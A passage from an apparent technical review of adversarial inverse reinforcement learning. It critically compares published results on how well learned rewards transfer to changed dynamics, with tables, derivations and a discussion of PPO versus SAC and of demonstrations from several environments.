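Ni and colleagues ran AIRL themselves but could not match its published performance, so they reported the higher, published score. This choice favored AIRL, but it makes f-IRL's 11-point lead hard to interpret, because the published score came from a different expert, a different reinforcement learning algorithm and, as Ni and colleagues note, an unknown number of demonstrations. Only f-IRL and MaxEnt IRL were tested under the same conditions. MaxEnt IRL, the older method, scored 4.4 points higher, but without a measure of spread this is weak evidence that it is the better method.

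Ni and colleagues mistakenly copied the maze figure of −29.9 as the baseline. With the correct baseline of −58.8, the normalised score rises from 0.50 to 0.53 for f-IRL and from 0.51 to 0.55 for MaxEnt IRL, so the error makes both methods look slightly worse without changing their order.

Ni and colleagues conclude from f-IRL's best-seed return of 232.5 that more data lets f-IRL beat the baselines by a large margin. But they compare this return with the baselines' earlier scores, and MaxEnt IRL might have improved just as much with the extra data.

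### Learning from stored experience

AIRL needs fresh data from the current policy for every update, which would be expensive on a real robot. Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021), in *OPIRL*, reduced this cost by training the reward and the policy on a replay buffer, a store of all past experience. The method splits the gap between learner and expert into two parts:

KL(p_learner ‖ p_expert) = E_learner[log(p_buffer / p_expert)] + KL(p_learner ‖ p_buffer).

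A discriminator trained on expert and buffer data can estimate the logarithm in the first part. The second part measures how far the current policy has moved from the stored data. Hoshino and colleagues replace it with an upper bound and rearrange the objective so that it uses only starting states and samples from the buffer.

Hoshino and colleagues introduced the buffer for efficiency, but it may also help retraining because the final discriminator has trained on data from unskilled policies, as in Sapora and colleagues' IRL++. In the transfer tests, Hoshino and colleagues also stopped reward learning after 500,000 steps, half the usual number, to avoid overfitting to the current policy.

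OPIRL's reward, like EAIRL's, depends on the action. Hoshino and colleagues tested it in the maze and on two altered ants, one with shortened front legs and one with all its legs twice as long. They trained the experts with SAC but do not name the algorithm they used for retraining. Over five seeds, the new policies had an average return of 621.9 on the ant with shortened legs, compared with 729.9 for the oracle, and −14.4 in the maze, compared with −8.4 for the oracle.

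The paper describes the performance on the altered ants as near-optimal, which is reasonable for the shortened legs but not for the doubled ones, where the new policies averaged 2,024.1 and the oracle 5,419.4. The standard deviation there was 1,434.5, so some runs went much better than others.

All the baselines were new runs. f-IRL, run with its original code and settings, did fairly well on the shortened ant (463.1) but returned −120.0 in the maze. Policies transferred to the maze without retraining got −32.1 and −36.0, so retraining on the f-IRL reward was worse than not retraining. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the failed methods had too little interaction with the source environment to recover a good reward even there. Retraining in the source maze would have tested this.

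### Comparing the scores

The table shows the scores for both tasks. The ± figures are standard deviations over five runs, and the last column shows the ant return as a percentage of the oracle's return in the same study.

| Study | Method | Maze | Ant | Share of ant oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | AIRL, state-only | −8.82 | 130.3 | 41% |
| | Oracle | −8.45 | 315.5 | 100% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | AIRL, state-only (rerun) | −8.07 ± 0.50 | 175.5 ± 27.3 | 41% |
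| | AIRL, state-action (rerun) | −19.28 ± 2.03 | 46.1 ± 14.4 | 11% |
| | EAIRL | −7.01 ± 0.61 | 348.4 ± 43.2 | 81% |
| | Oracle | −4.98 ± 0.29 | 432.7 ± 14.4 | 100% |
| Ni and colleagues | MaxEnt IRL | not run | 145.5 | 46% |
| | f-IRL | not run | 141.1 | 45% |
| | Oracle (copied) | not run | 315.5 | 100% |
| Hoshino and colleagues | AIRL (rerun) | −44.4 ± 12.0 | −9.1 ± 33.0 | −1% |
| | f-IRL (rerun) | −120.0 ± 31.0 | 463.1 ± 113.6 | 63% |
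| | OPIRL | −14.4 ± 1.2 | 621.9 ± 5.0 | 85% |
| | Oracle | −8.4 ± 2.2 | 729.9 ± 9.1 | 100% |

Raw returns from different studies are not comparable because the oracles' scores vary widely. Qureshi and colleagues' oracle for the ant scored 37% more than Fu and colleagues', although both used TRPO, and Arnob's SAC oracle averaged 1,089. EAIRL's return of 348.4 would therefore beat Fu and colleagues' oracle but reach only about a third of Arnob's.

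The tasks also changed. Hoshino and colleagues say that their ant's front legs were shortened, but not that they were disabled, and an ant with working short legs would have an easier task. This could be why f-IRL scored 463.1 in their test and 141.1 in Ni and colleagues' test. In the maze, Hoshino and colleagues used 16 demonstrations to get a variety of goal positions, whereas the original goal stayed in one place.

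Fu, Qureshi and Hoshino and their colleagues ran all the methods themselves, so rows from the same study are comparable. In Ni and colleagues' study, only the two new runs can be compared with each other. Results from different studies can be roughly compared as percentages of the oracle's return, though a weak oracle raises every method's percentage.

By that measure, the gap on the ant has narrowed considerably since 2017. The best evidence comes from Qureshi and colleagues. In their rerun, state-only AIRL reached 41% of the oracle's return, the same share as in the original study, while EAIRL reached 81%. OPIRL reached 85%, but on a different ant.

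The gap to the oracle in the maze has not narrowed. It was 0.37 points in the original study, 2.03 for EAIRL and 6.0 for OPIRL. When Qureshi and colleagues reran state-only AIRL, even it fell 3.09 points short, far more than the variation between seeds would explain. A gap of this size does not necessarily mean that the agent missed the goal, since a slower or longer route also lowers the return.

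PEMIRL, the 2019 method that later appeared in the Arctic shipping study, was also tested with a moved wall and a disabled ant. It learns from demonstrations of several related tasks and infers from a new demonstration which task the expert is performing. Its transfer scores depend on both that inference and the reward, so they do not belong in the same table.

### Changing gravity and adding wind

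Two later studies changed the dynamics in other ways. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, changed the gravity for four simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant). They wanted to stop adversarial rewards from depending on the old dynamics and the latest policy.

They first demonstrated the second fault. During GAIL training on the half-cheetah, they saved the discriminator every five iterations. They trained a separate policy on the true reward and kept its data, which ranged from poor running to good. The early discriminators were better at telling poor running from the expert's. The final ones could not tell them apart, and they gave poor running a higher reward than good running.

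The method, DARL, averages the rewards from all the saved discriminators. Saving one every five iterations over a run of 500 gives 100 discriminators, including early ones that can still guide a policy that has just started to learn.

To reduce the reward's dependence on the dynamics, DARL limits the information about the next state that reaches the discriminator. An action-dependent reward can store the old dynamics only if the network can infer where an action used to lead. DARL therefore passes the state and the action through separate encoders and gives the discriminator only their outputs. Another network is trained to predict the next state from these outputs, and the encoders are trained to make its predictions fail.

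This also removes information that the reward may need. A robot that is running fast now will still be running fast a moment later, so hiding its next speed partly hides its current one. Luo and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to the weight of this penalty, and that too large a weight discards useful information. They used 0.0003 for Hopper and Walker2d, 0.01 for HalfCheetah and 1 for Ant. In a real application, there would be no true reward to help choose the weight.

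The transfer test used 20 gravity values drawn from between 5.3 and 18.0 (normal gravity is about 9.8), with one picked at random before each trajectory. The researchers trained new policies with PPO and reimplemented the baselines. DARL's learning curves were close to the oracle's, and its policies sometimes learned faster. Policies trained on the rewards from GAIL and both versions of AIRL failed to learn.

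Luo and colleagues also measured how often the learned reward gave correct guidance. They trained a policy on the learned reward and calculated the share of updates after which the policy's return under that reward and its true return had moved in the same direction.

| Robot | DARL | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, state-action | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
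| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

A reward unrelated to the task would score about 0.5, and some of these rewards scored lower. The measure covers only the policies that each reward produced, so a high score does not rule out errors on other policies.

The clearest result about dynamics comes from running DARL on the half-cheetah without the penalty on next-state information. The frozen reward could still train a new policy under the original gravity, but under changed gravity the new policy learned nothing. The original AIRL experiments lacked this comparison between source and target. It shows that a reward can work in its own environment and fail when the dynamics change, and that limiting next-state information can help.

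Changing gravity is a milder test than disabling a leg, because the old policy may still work. Luo and colleagues report only that DARL did no worse than policies transferred without retraining. When they also changed joint damping, DARL's return on Ant fell far below that of the transferred policy. They suggest that the encoders work poorly with Ant's many state and action variables.

PIRO's transfer test is less informative. In 2025, Chen and colleagues learned a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft in calm conditions and used it in a version with random wind. They show pictures of sample landings, most of them successful, but they report no returns and no comparison with an oracle or a transferred policy. A policy trained in calm conditions might have landed just as well. In a 7 × 7 grid, they also recovered a state-only reward that closely matched the true one, but they did not change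 the dynamics.

### AIRL as a baseline

Most of these studies compare their method with AIRL, but AIRL's performance varied greatly from study to study. The table shows how well AIRL imitated the expert on a standard ant, before any change in dynamics. The figures from Fu et al., Qureshi et al., Ni et al. and Luo et al. are for the state-only version.

| Study | Demonstrations | AIRL return | Expert return | Share |
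|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 50 | 1,089.3 | 1,537.9 | 71% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | 20 | 271.3 | 935.1 | 29% |
| Ni and colleagues | 1 | −54.7 | 5,926.2 | −1% |
| Hoshino and colleagues | 1 | −44.0 | 4,875.1 | −1% |
| Luo and colleagues | 8 | 2,719.1 | 2,958.4 | 92% |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 | 991.4 | 5,926.2 | 17% |

The lowest scores came from studies with a single demonstration, but too little data does not fully explain them. With 16 demonstrations, AIRL's return was still only 21.7 in Hoshino and colleagues' study and −49.7 in Ni and colleagues'. Hoshino and colleagues blame a limit of 1 million training steps and add that small differences in settings can make AIRL fail. The reinforcement learning algorithm may also matter, since Ni and colleagues replaced TRPO with SAC.

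If AIRL cannot imitate the expert in the source environment, its reward will probably be poor everywhere. Hoshino and colleagues' AIRL scores in the maze and on the shortened ant are therefore weak evidence about transfer. Their paper also describes AIRL with an action-dependent reward but does not specify which version they ran. The action-dependent version had already failed both tasks in the original study.

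The AIRL failures that Luo and colleagues report are more informative, because their AIRL policies had imitated the expert well. Changed gravity may not be the only cause, since GAIL's reward also failed to train good policies under the original gravity. Their AIRL reward network also had three hidden layers, making it much larger than the original linear function and giving it more freedom to fit the latest policy. Repeating their test with a linear reward would show whether the network's size contributed to the failure.

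## How the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm changes the outcome

AIRL did well in some studies and failed completely in others, perhaps partly because the groups ran different reinforcement learning algorithms inside it. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned AIRL rewards with PPO and with SAC, then trained new policies on each reward with both algorithms. The rewards learned with PPO transferred well, especially when SAC trained the new policy. The rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy.

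### On-policy and off-policy learning

PPO and TRPO are on-policy algorithms, which update the policy using experience it has just collected and then discard that experience. SAC is off-policy and learns from random samples of a replay buffer, many of which come from older versions of the policy, so it usually needs much less new experience. It also adds an entropy bonus, weighted by α, to the reward.

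A retraining test involves choosing a reinforcement learning algorithm twice. While adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is learning the reward, the algorithm determines which behaviour the discriminator is trained on and how quickly the policy catches up with the expert, so it can change the reward itself. Once the reward is frozen, the algorithm affects only how well a new policy learns from it. The AIRL code in the open-source library `imitation` lets users choose the algorithm and accepts SAC policies, while the library's documentation gives an example with PPO. Two groups can therefore report AIRL results after running quite different methods.

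### AIRL with a replay buffer

In 2020, Arnob replaced TRPO with SAC inside AIRL and trained the discriminator on samples from the replay buffer. AIRL usually trains the policy on f − log π, which already contains an entropy bonus, and SAC adds its own. Arnob therefore compared this signal with the reward g alone, testing each with a state-only and an action-dependent g. On the healthy ant, the policy did best when trained directly on a state-only g. The comparison used a single random seed, and Arnob did not repeat it because the differences were so large.

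Arnob's version imitated experts at least as well as DAC, an off-policy relative of GAIL, on four standard robots. Fu and colleagues had used an action-dependent reward for their best imitation and a state-only reward for transfer. Arnob used the same state-only set-up for both, so Fu and colleagues' training method may partly explain why they saw poor imitation with state-only rewards.

Arnob then tested transfer to a changed agent (the disabled ant) and to changed surroundings (the maze with the moved wall). Training on the learned reward failed on the disabled ant, although SAC could solve that task with the true reward. In the maze, the agent completed the task, but its performance varied widely between seeds. The paper shows the transfer results only as curves.

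Arnob continued to train the policy that had already learned the source task, so these were not strict retraining tests. Arnob notes that this policy explored little. On the ant, it would also have started from a sideways gait that no longer worked, so the result can't show whether the reward or the starting policy was at fault. In the maze, results improved when an expert took between 0 and 100 steps before the learner took over, which suggests that exploration was part of the difficulty.

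### Crossing PPO and SAC

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou separated the two choices by running all four combinations of PPO and SAC. They used five pairs of environments and five random seeds:

| Source | Target | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze-Right | PointMaze-Left | The way round the wall is on the other side |
| PointMaze-Right | PointMaze-Multi | The maze has several barriers |
| PointMaze-Double | PointMaze-Multi | The maze has one more barrier |
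| Ant | Ant-Disabled | Two legs are disabled |
| Ant | Ant-Lengthened | The legs are twice as long |

For comparison, they also ran OPIRL, a cloned policy without retraining, a random policy, and an oracle that SAC trained on the true reward. They describe the results as follows:

| | New policy trained with PPO | New policy trained with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward learned with PPO** | Good on the first maze pair, behind SAC elsewhere | Best on all five pairs, close to the oracle |
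| **Reward learned with SAC** | Poor | Poor |

The algorithm used to learn the reward mattered more than the one used to train a new policy on it. SAC could train good policies on the rewards learned with PPO, so its failure on the other rewards was not a general weakness of SAC in these targets. The effect of the retraining algorithm is harder to judge, because every new policy had only 1 million steps and the only oracle used SAC. PPO may have needed more training, which an oracle trained with PPO would have shown.

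The two transfers to PointMaze-Multi gave similar results with the best combination, although one source maze was simpler than the other. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou take this as a sign that PPO had separated the reward from the source dynamics. The results would also be similar if both rewards rose towards the goal, which may be all these mazes require.

The results appear only as curves. A companion paper on the same experiments, *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), has plots with more legible axes. These suggest that "close to the oracle" overstates the results for the ants. The axes run to about 800 for the disabled ant and 3,000 for the lengthened one in the plots that include the oracle, but to about 600 and 1,750 in plots of the best combination alone. If each axis fits its highest curve, the new policies reached very roughly 75% and 58%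 of the oracle's return.

The comparison also has two gaps. First, according to an early version of the companion paper, reward learning ran for over three times as many steps with PPO as with SAC: 5 million versus 1.5 million in the mazes, and 10 million versus 3 million on the ant. These lengths were intended to let each policy converge. Second, neither paper retrains new policies in the source environment, so the SAC rewards may have been unable to train a new policy in any environment.

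### Entropy, variance or a vanishing signal

The two papers explain the same results differently. The companion paper blames SAC's entropy bonus. It assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that training reproduces the optimal policy π*. The learned reward is then

r′(s) = r_true(s) + γE[f(s′)] − f(s) + γαE[log π*(a′|s′)],

where f here is an arbitrary function of the state that acts as a shaping potential. The last term cancels the bonus that SAC pays for varied actions in the next state. It depends on the policy and on where actions lead, so it ties the reward to the source dynamics.

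This argument has two problems. First, the derivation takes π* to be optimal without an entropy bonus. In a finite problem with one best action per state, such a policy chooses that action with probability 1, so log π* is 0 and the extra term disappears. Second, AIRL has an entropy bonus even when PPO trains the policy, because the signal f − log π contains one with a weight of 1. SAC would only increase that weight, for example to 1.2 with the α of 0.2 that Arnob used on the healthy ant. It isn't obvious why this would turn success into failure.

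Zhang, Zhou and Zhou instead blame the variance of off-policy updates. Old data comes from a policy π_b that differs from the current policy π, and an algorithm can correct for this by multiplying each update by the ratio

ρ = π(a|s) / π_b(a|s).

The ratio ρ averages 1 but varies between actions. If the old policy chose two actions equally often and the current one chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, ρ is 1.8 for the first action and 0.2 for the second, a variance of 0.64. With on-policy data, ρ is always 1, so its variance is 0. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou argue that the extra variance makes updates unstable and that AIRL needs stable training to recover the reward accurately.

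However, standard SAC does not use this ratio. It estimates values by sampling the next action from the current policy, and the update that Arnob gives for off-policy AIRL contains no ρ. The derivation also uses a formula for the variance of a product that holds only when the two factors are independent, but here both depend on the action. The paper does not measure the variance of the updates, so the experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. Off-policy learning could still destabilise AIRL in other ways.

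An off-policy algorithm without an entropy bonus could help separate the two explanations. The companion paper includes ten runs of AIRL with one such algorithm, TD3, but only for imitation in the source maze. Returns differed greatly between seeds, so rewards from those runs would be a poor test of transfer.

A third possibility comes from the algorithm listing in both papers. It freezes log D − log(1 − D), the whole training signal, where Fu and colleagues froze g. With the best possible discriminator, this signal equals

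log(p_expert / p_learner),

which is 0 everywhere once the policy matches the expert. SAC is the better imitator. In the companion paper's tests on four robots, it learned faster than PPO and nearly matched the expert. If the listing is literal, SAC's success at imitation would leave less signal to freeze, and PPO's weaker imitation would leave more. This would also fit Arnob's success in the maze with SAC in both stages, because Arnob trained on g. The listing may only be shorthand, since the theory in both papers concerns a state-only reward. Repeating the experiment with g frozen in all four combinations would settle the question.

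### The rank condition

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou looked for the fault in the algorithm because they believed they had ruled out a fault in AIRL. Their argument concerns when a state-only reward can still contain shaping. Fu and colleagues had ruled this out by requiring chains of links between all states. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou call this condition overly restrictive and replace it with one on the matrix P, whose entries give the probability that the expert moves from each state to each other state. The condition is

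rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. Each row of P sums to 1, so P − I turns any constant function of the state into 0, and its rank can't exceed |S| − 1. When the rank equals |S| − 1, constant functions are the only ones that it turns into 0. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou conclude that the potential f must then be constant when γ is close to 1, which leaves the learned reward equal to the true one up to a constant.

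In a finite environment, the condition means that the expert ends up in the same closed set of states wherever it starts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give an example that violates it, with three states, two of which the agent can never leave. A robot that can't get up after a fall would violate it too, since it would stay down from some starting states and keep walking from others.

Meeting the rank condition isn't enough. Suppose an agent on a chessboard must move to a neighbouring square at every step, and the expert goes to a goal square and then moves back and forth between it and one neighbour. The expert ends up alternating between these two squares wherever it starts, so the rank condition holds. But every move takes the agent from white to black or from black to white, so a learned reward could contain a potential of 0 on white squares and 10 on black ones. With γ = 0.9, this adds 0.9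 × 10 − 0 = 9 to the reward of every white square and 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 to that of every black square. The additions cancel along every path, and no demonstration could reveal them.

If the target environment lets the agent stand still, the agent can collect the extra 9 at every step by staying on any white square, and it may never go to the goal. A γ closer to 1 doesn't help, because the two additions then approach 10 and −10.

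The proof misses this case because it averages over the expert's actions. This removes the comparison between different actions in the same state, which is what restricts the potential. Fu and colleagues' older condition correctly excludes the chessboard, where no square leads to both colours in one step and so no chain of links connects white to black. The example means that the rank condition can't rule out a fault in AIRL, but it doesn't show that AIRL fails in the point maze, where movement is less rigid.

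### Random transitions and local movement

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also claim that the rank condition almost always holds in large environments. Since the transition probabilities are usually unknown, they treat P as random. For each state, they draw a random positive number for every possible next state and divide each number by the sum. They then use random matrix theory, which studies the typical properties of large matrices with random entries, to describe the singular values of P − I. These values measure how strongly the matrix stretches or shrinks different inputs, and the rank is the number of them that are not 0. One singular value is exactly 0, and the others differ from 1 by at most order |S|^(−1/4). Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agreed with this.

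The result depends heavily on the random draw, which makes it possible to jump from any state to any other in a single step. An agent in a maze moves only to nearby positions, and a robot's joints can't change angle instantly. Take an agent that moves at random to one of four neighbouring cells on a square grid whose opposite edges join. The smallest non-zero singular value of P − I is

(1 − cos(2π/n)) / 2

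on an n × n grid. That is about 0.011 for 900 cells and 0.004 for 2,500. The rank condition still holds, but the margin shrinks towards 0 as the grid grows, whereas the theorem predicts singular values ever closer to 1. A real expert would not move at random, but its moves would be just as local.

The paper models obstacles by setting some of the probabilities to 0. The proof covers only cases where obstacles affect a limited number of states, and the conclusion leaves this restriction for future work. In the paper's maze simulations, the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers got wider. According to the companion paper, no one can check the condition in the real world when the dynamics are unknown.

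AIRL's original guarantee also does not cover random transitions, because it assumes deterministic dynamics. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the separation of reward from shaping as only approximate when transitions are random.

### AIRL's earlier failures

The companion paper argues that AIRL with SAC is an unfair baseline for transfer, and says that studies including those by Arnob and by Hoshino and colleagues used it. The crossed experiment supports this argument. Whatever the mechanism, replacing SAC with PPO during reward learning turned poor transfer into good transfer, and four of the five pairs came from or resembled the tasks in those studies.

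SAC is a weaker explanation for failures of imitation. Ni and colleagues could not get AIRL to work with SAC on three robots, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues reached nearly expert performance with the same pairing on two of them, Hopper and Walker2d. The second group updated the policy several times for each discriminator update and recorded a million steps from the expert, so Ni and colleagues' settings or their much smaller number of demonstrations may have caused the failure.

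Transfer also fell short in experiments without SAC. Fu and colleagues used TRPO in both stages, and their results on the disabled ant were still well below the oracle's. The AIRL rewards failed in Luo and colleagues' gravity test, where PPO trained the new policies.

Some off-policy methods have learned rewards that could train new policies, including f-IRL with SAC in both stages and OPIRL with its replay buffer. The problem therefore seems specific to the way some groups combined SAC with AIRL's discriminator. A poor AIRL score from such a combination is weak evidence against AIRL and is easy for a new method to beat.

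## Rewards learned from demonstrations in several environments

Nearly all the rewards discussed so far came from demonstrations in a single environment. Researchers can instead record the expert pursuing the same goal under several dynamics, so that one recording can rule out reward functions that fit another. This greatly improves transfer in small tabular problems, where the best policy can be computed exactly. The results with neural networks are less consistent, and on some robots a copied policy transferred better than any learned reward.

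### What a second environment adds

In the blocked corridor, the expert's move to the left fits both a reward for reaching the goal and stored advantages that favour going left. Suppose the expert gives a second demonstration after the wall has moved, and goes right, through R, to the goal. The stored advantages can't explain this demonstration. It also rules out a reward of −2 at R, because the trip wouldn't then be worth making.

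An expert that acts with an entropy bonus gives away more, since the probability of each action shows how strongly the expert prefers it. If π₁ is the expert's policy in one environment, every reward that explains it has the form

r(s, a) = log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γE₁[V₁(s′)],

where V₁ can be any function of the state and E₁ is the average over next states under the first dynamics. Demonstrations reveal π₁ but not V₁. With 20 states and 5 actions, this leaves 20 numbers free.

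A second environment gives another expression for the same reward, in terms of π₂, V₂ and E₂. Setting the two expressions equal gives 100 equations, one for each state and action, with 40 unknowns. These equations determine the reward up to a constant if the dynamics differ enough, but if the dynamics are identical, they only relate V₂ to V₁ and the reward is as uncertain as before.

Villin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to learn the reward when the learner knows the expert's policies. In practice the learner has only a limited number of demonstrations, so it matters which environments the expert gives them in.

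### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Villin and colleagues' method starts from a fixed set of environments. In each round, the algorithm picks one, receives a demonstration there, and re-estimates the reward from all the demonstrations so far.

To pick an environment, the algorithm estimates how sensitive the expert's behaviour there would be to each possible change in the reward. If a change would leave the expert's behaviour the same, no number of demonstrations in that environment can detect it. The algorithm stores these sensitivities in a matrix H_P for each environment P, adds up the matrices of past demonstrations in H, and picks the environment with the largest gain:

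log det(I + H^(−1/2) H_P H^(−1/2)).

For example, suppose the reward has two unknown parts, and the learner has 10 units of information about the first and 1 unit about the second. Environment A would add 1 unit about the first part, and environment B would add 0.5 units about the second. A's gain is log(1 + 1/10), or about 0.10, and B's is log(1 + 0.5/1), or about 0.41. The algorithm picks B, although A would add more information.

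The paper proves that, after a warm-up that cycles through all the environments, the worst-case loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available. For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term for the parts of the reward that none of the training environments reveals. This term doesn't shrink with more demonstrations, though a better set of environments can reduce it.

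### Losses under 1,000 unseen dynamics

The main experiment used random tabular problems with 20 states and 5 actions. For each of 20 random seeds, the researchers built sets of ten training environments and graded each set by how much its environments' blind spots differed. The four grades were equivalent, similar, uniformly diverse (all pairs about equally different) and arbitrarily diverse (some environments much more isolated than others). Each method received 100 demonstrations of 100 steps. They then tested the methods trained on the two diverse grades under 1,000 unseen dynamics. For methods that learn a reward, the researchers computed the best policy for each new environment, so poor exploration could not affect the result.

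The comparison included environment design, an earlier way of choosing environments introduced in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022). It also included RIME, which uses demonstrations from several environments to train a single policy, without learning a reward. The table gives the largest loss across the 1,000 unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100.

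| Method | Environments with demonstrations | Loss, uniformly diverse set | Loss, arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active selection | Several | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after a warm-up | Several | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, taking environments in turn | Several | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Environment design | Several | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| RIME | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
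| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |

The table has no optimal returns for comparison, so it shows which methods did better but not how serious each loss was.

With uniformly diverse environments, most of the improvement came from using more than one environment. Taking them in turn reduced the loss of IRL from 18.18 to 3.15, and active selection reduced it by only another 9%. Active selection helped more in the arbitrarily diverse sets, where its loss was about a third lower than with taking turns. In those sets, the algorithm concentrated on environments that transferred well to most of the others and on the most isolated one.

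The label "uniformly diverse" may be misleading. The researchers measured diversity by the angle between two environments' sets of undetectable reward changes, excluding the constant, which is undetectable in every environment. They aimed for about 0.79 radians between every pair, but the average they report is 0.03, compared with 0.00 for the similar sets. Unless this average is a misprint, the column provides little evidence about environments that all differ strongly from one another.

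### Why cloning beat IRL from one environment

Behavioural cloning lost less than single-environment IRL on both kinds of training set (15.05 against 18.18, and 20.01 against 24.36). The standard errors were at most 0.18, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. This contradicts the unqualified belief that rewards transfer better than policies.

That belief is about the true reward, but a learner with one environment has only a set of candidates, one for each choice of V₁ in the formula above. Setting V₁ to zero gives the reward log π₁(a|s), which makes a new agent copy the old policy under any dynamics, so cloning amounts to choosing this candidate. The IRL method produced a different candidate because it left at zero every part of the reward that the demonstrations did not determine, and in the worst case this candidate did worse than cloning.

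The random problems also favoured cloning. The reward depended on both the state and the action, so an action that earned a high reward in a given state earned the same reward there in every environment, whatever state it led to. In the tabular test by Fu and colleagues, the reward depended only on the state, and repeating the expert's old actions was almost useless after the dynamics changed. A state-only IRL method might have beaten cloning on such a problem, but Villin and colleagues did not test one.

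Reward learning did better than imitation when both had demonstrations from several environments. On the uniformly diverse sets, RIME, an imitation method, lost 4.91, while IRL that took the environments in turn lost 3.15. The advantage of a reward over a policy therefore depended on demonstrations varied enough to narrow down the candidate rewards.

GAIL's result adds a comparison missing from the original AIRL experiments. The paper describes only cloning and RIME as running one policy in every environment, which implies that GAIL's score came from new policies optimised for its discriminator. If so, a frozen discriminator did worse under new dynamics than either a cloned policy or an ordinary IRL reward, and far worse on the arbitrarily diverse sets.

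### Learning from mazes with no way out

Villin and colleagues also tested active selection on 100 random mazes. Each was a 7 × 7 grid with three goal cells, where the agent earned a reward by waiting. The mazes had the same goals and starting cell but different walls. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking mazes in turn reached with 100. With a warm-up, it caught up after about 60. These losses cover the 100 mazes available for training, so they show how efficiently the method uses demonstrations but don't show how well the reward transfers to new mazes.

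In about a third of the mazes, walls cut the agent off from every goal, but the algorithm often chose these mazes for demonstrations. In a maze with an open route, the expert heads for a goal and reveals little about the cells it ignores. If it can't reach any goal but still has room to move, an expert with an entropy bonus chooses its actions uniformly at random. This shows that no reachable cell is better than another, which rules out many spurious rewards at once.

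The inference relies on a precise model of the expert. A person blocked from reaching a goal might stop moving or search the walls for a gap, and the algorithm could wrongly infer a preference for certain cells. The paper covers experts who behave as if they had a slightly wrong reward, but the resulting error doesn't disappear with more demonstrations.

Kleine Buening and colleagues wrote earlier that unsolvable mazes provide no information. The two views are compatible if their mazes left the agent little space to move, because an expert confined to one cell reveals nothing about its goals.

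### Environment design

Environment design picks the environment where the current knowledge of the reward is likely to cause the largest loss. The tabular version, ED-BIRL, has four steps:

1. Sample many reward functions that fit the demonstrations so far.
2. For each available environment, find the policy with the lowest average loss across these rewards.
3. Choose the environment where even this compromise policy loses the most.
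4. Ask the expert for a demonstration there and repeat.

Suppose the goal is equally likely to be at either end of a T-junction, and reaching it gives a reward of 1. Any policy that commits to one side loses 0.5 on average, so a demonstration there would be useful. If both possible goals lie along the same corridor, the agent can walk through both with little loss, so the method chooses a different environment for the demonstration.

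In a tabular maze with three goals and lava to avoid, ED-BIRL found all three goals and most of the lava after demonstrations in three chosen mazes. Repeated demonstrations in a fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal. Randomly generated mazes didn't reveal all the goals either, because varying the maze helps only if it changes what the expert does, and the expert kept going to the same goal.

For continuous tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues extended AIRL with neural networks. Each environment has its own discriminator, policy and shaping term h, but all environments share one state-only reward g. The advantages differ between environments, so each h can account for the advantages in its own environment, while g has to work in all of them.

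The tests used a continuous maze and four simulated robots with altered gravity and body features. For each task, the researchers prepared 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 different ones for testing. Every method received 50 demonstrations, either all from the unmodified environment or spread over five environments (ten for the maze). The researchers then trained new PPO policies on the frozen rewards in the test environments, but for GAIL and behavioral cloning they reused the policies already learned. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the expert's. The ± figures are standard errors.

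| Task | AIRL, chosen environments | AIRL, random environments | AIRL, one environment | GAIL policy | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 | 17 ± 1 | 22 ± 0 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 | 34 ± 1 | 27 ± 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 | −6 ± 1 | −14 ± 1 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 | 110 ± 1 | 130 ± 1 |
| Ant | −86 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 | −97 ± 5 | 75 ± 4 | 69 ± 2 |

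(The cloned Hopper policy's score comes from the appendix. The main text gives −6.)

Learning the reward from demonstrations in several environments clearly helped on Hopper and probably on HalfCheetah. The evidence that it helps to choose those environments carefully is weaker. Random choice did slightly better on those two robots, and careful choice did better in the maze and on Swimmer by at most about one and a half standard errors.

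On Swimmer and Ant, the old policies transferred well and the new ones did not, which is the opposite of what reward learning promises. The changes to these robots evidently did not require new behaviour. On Ant, the AIRL rewards had also failed in the environments used for demonstrations, with scores between −71 and −73. A score of −86 corresponds to a return of roughly −2,000 on the unmodified ant, far below the −34 from random actions. The paper notes that AIRL is known to fail on the standard ant, so the Ant results don't show whether using several environments helps when a reward already works.

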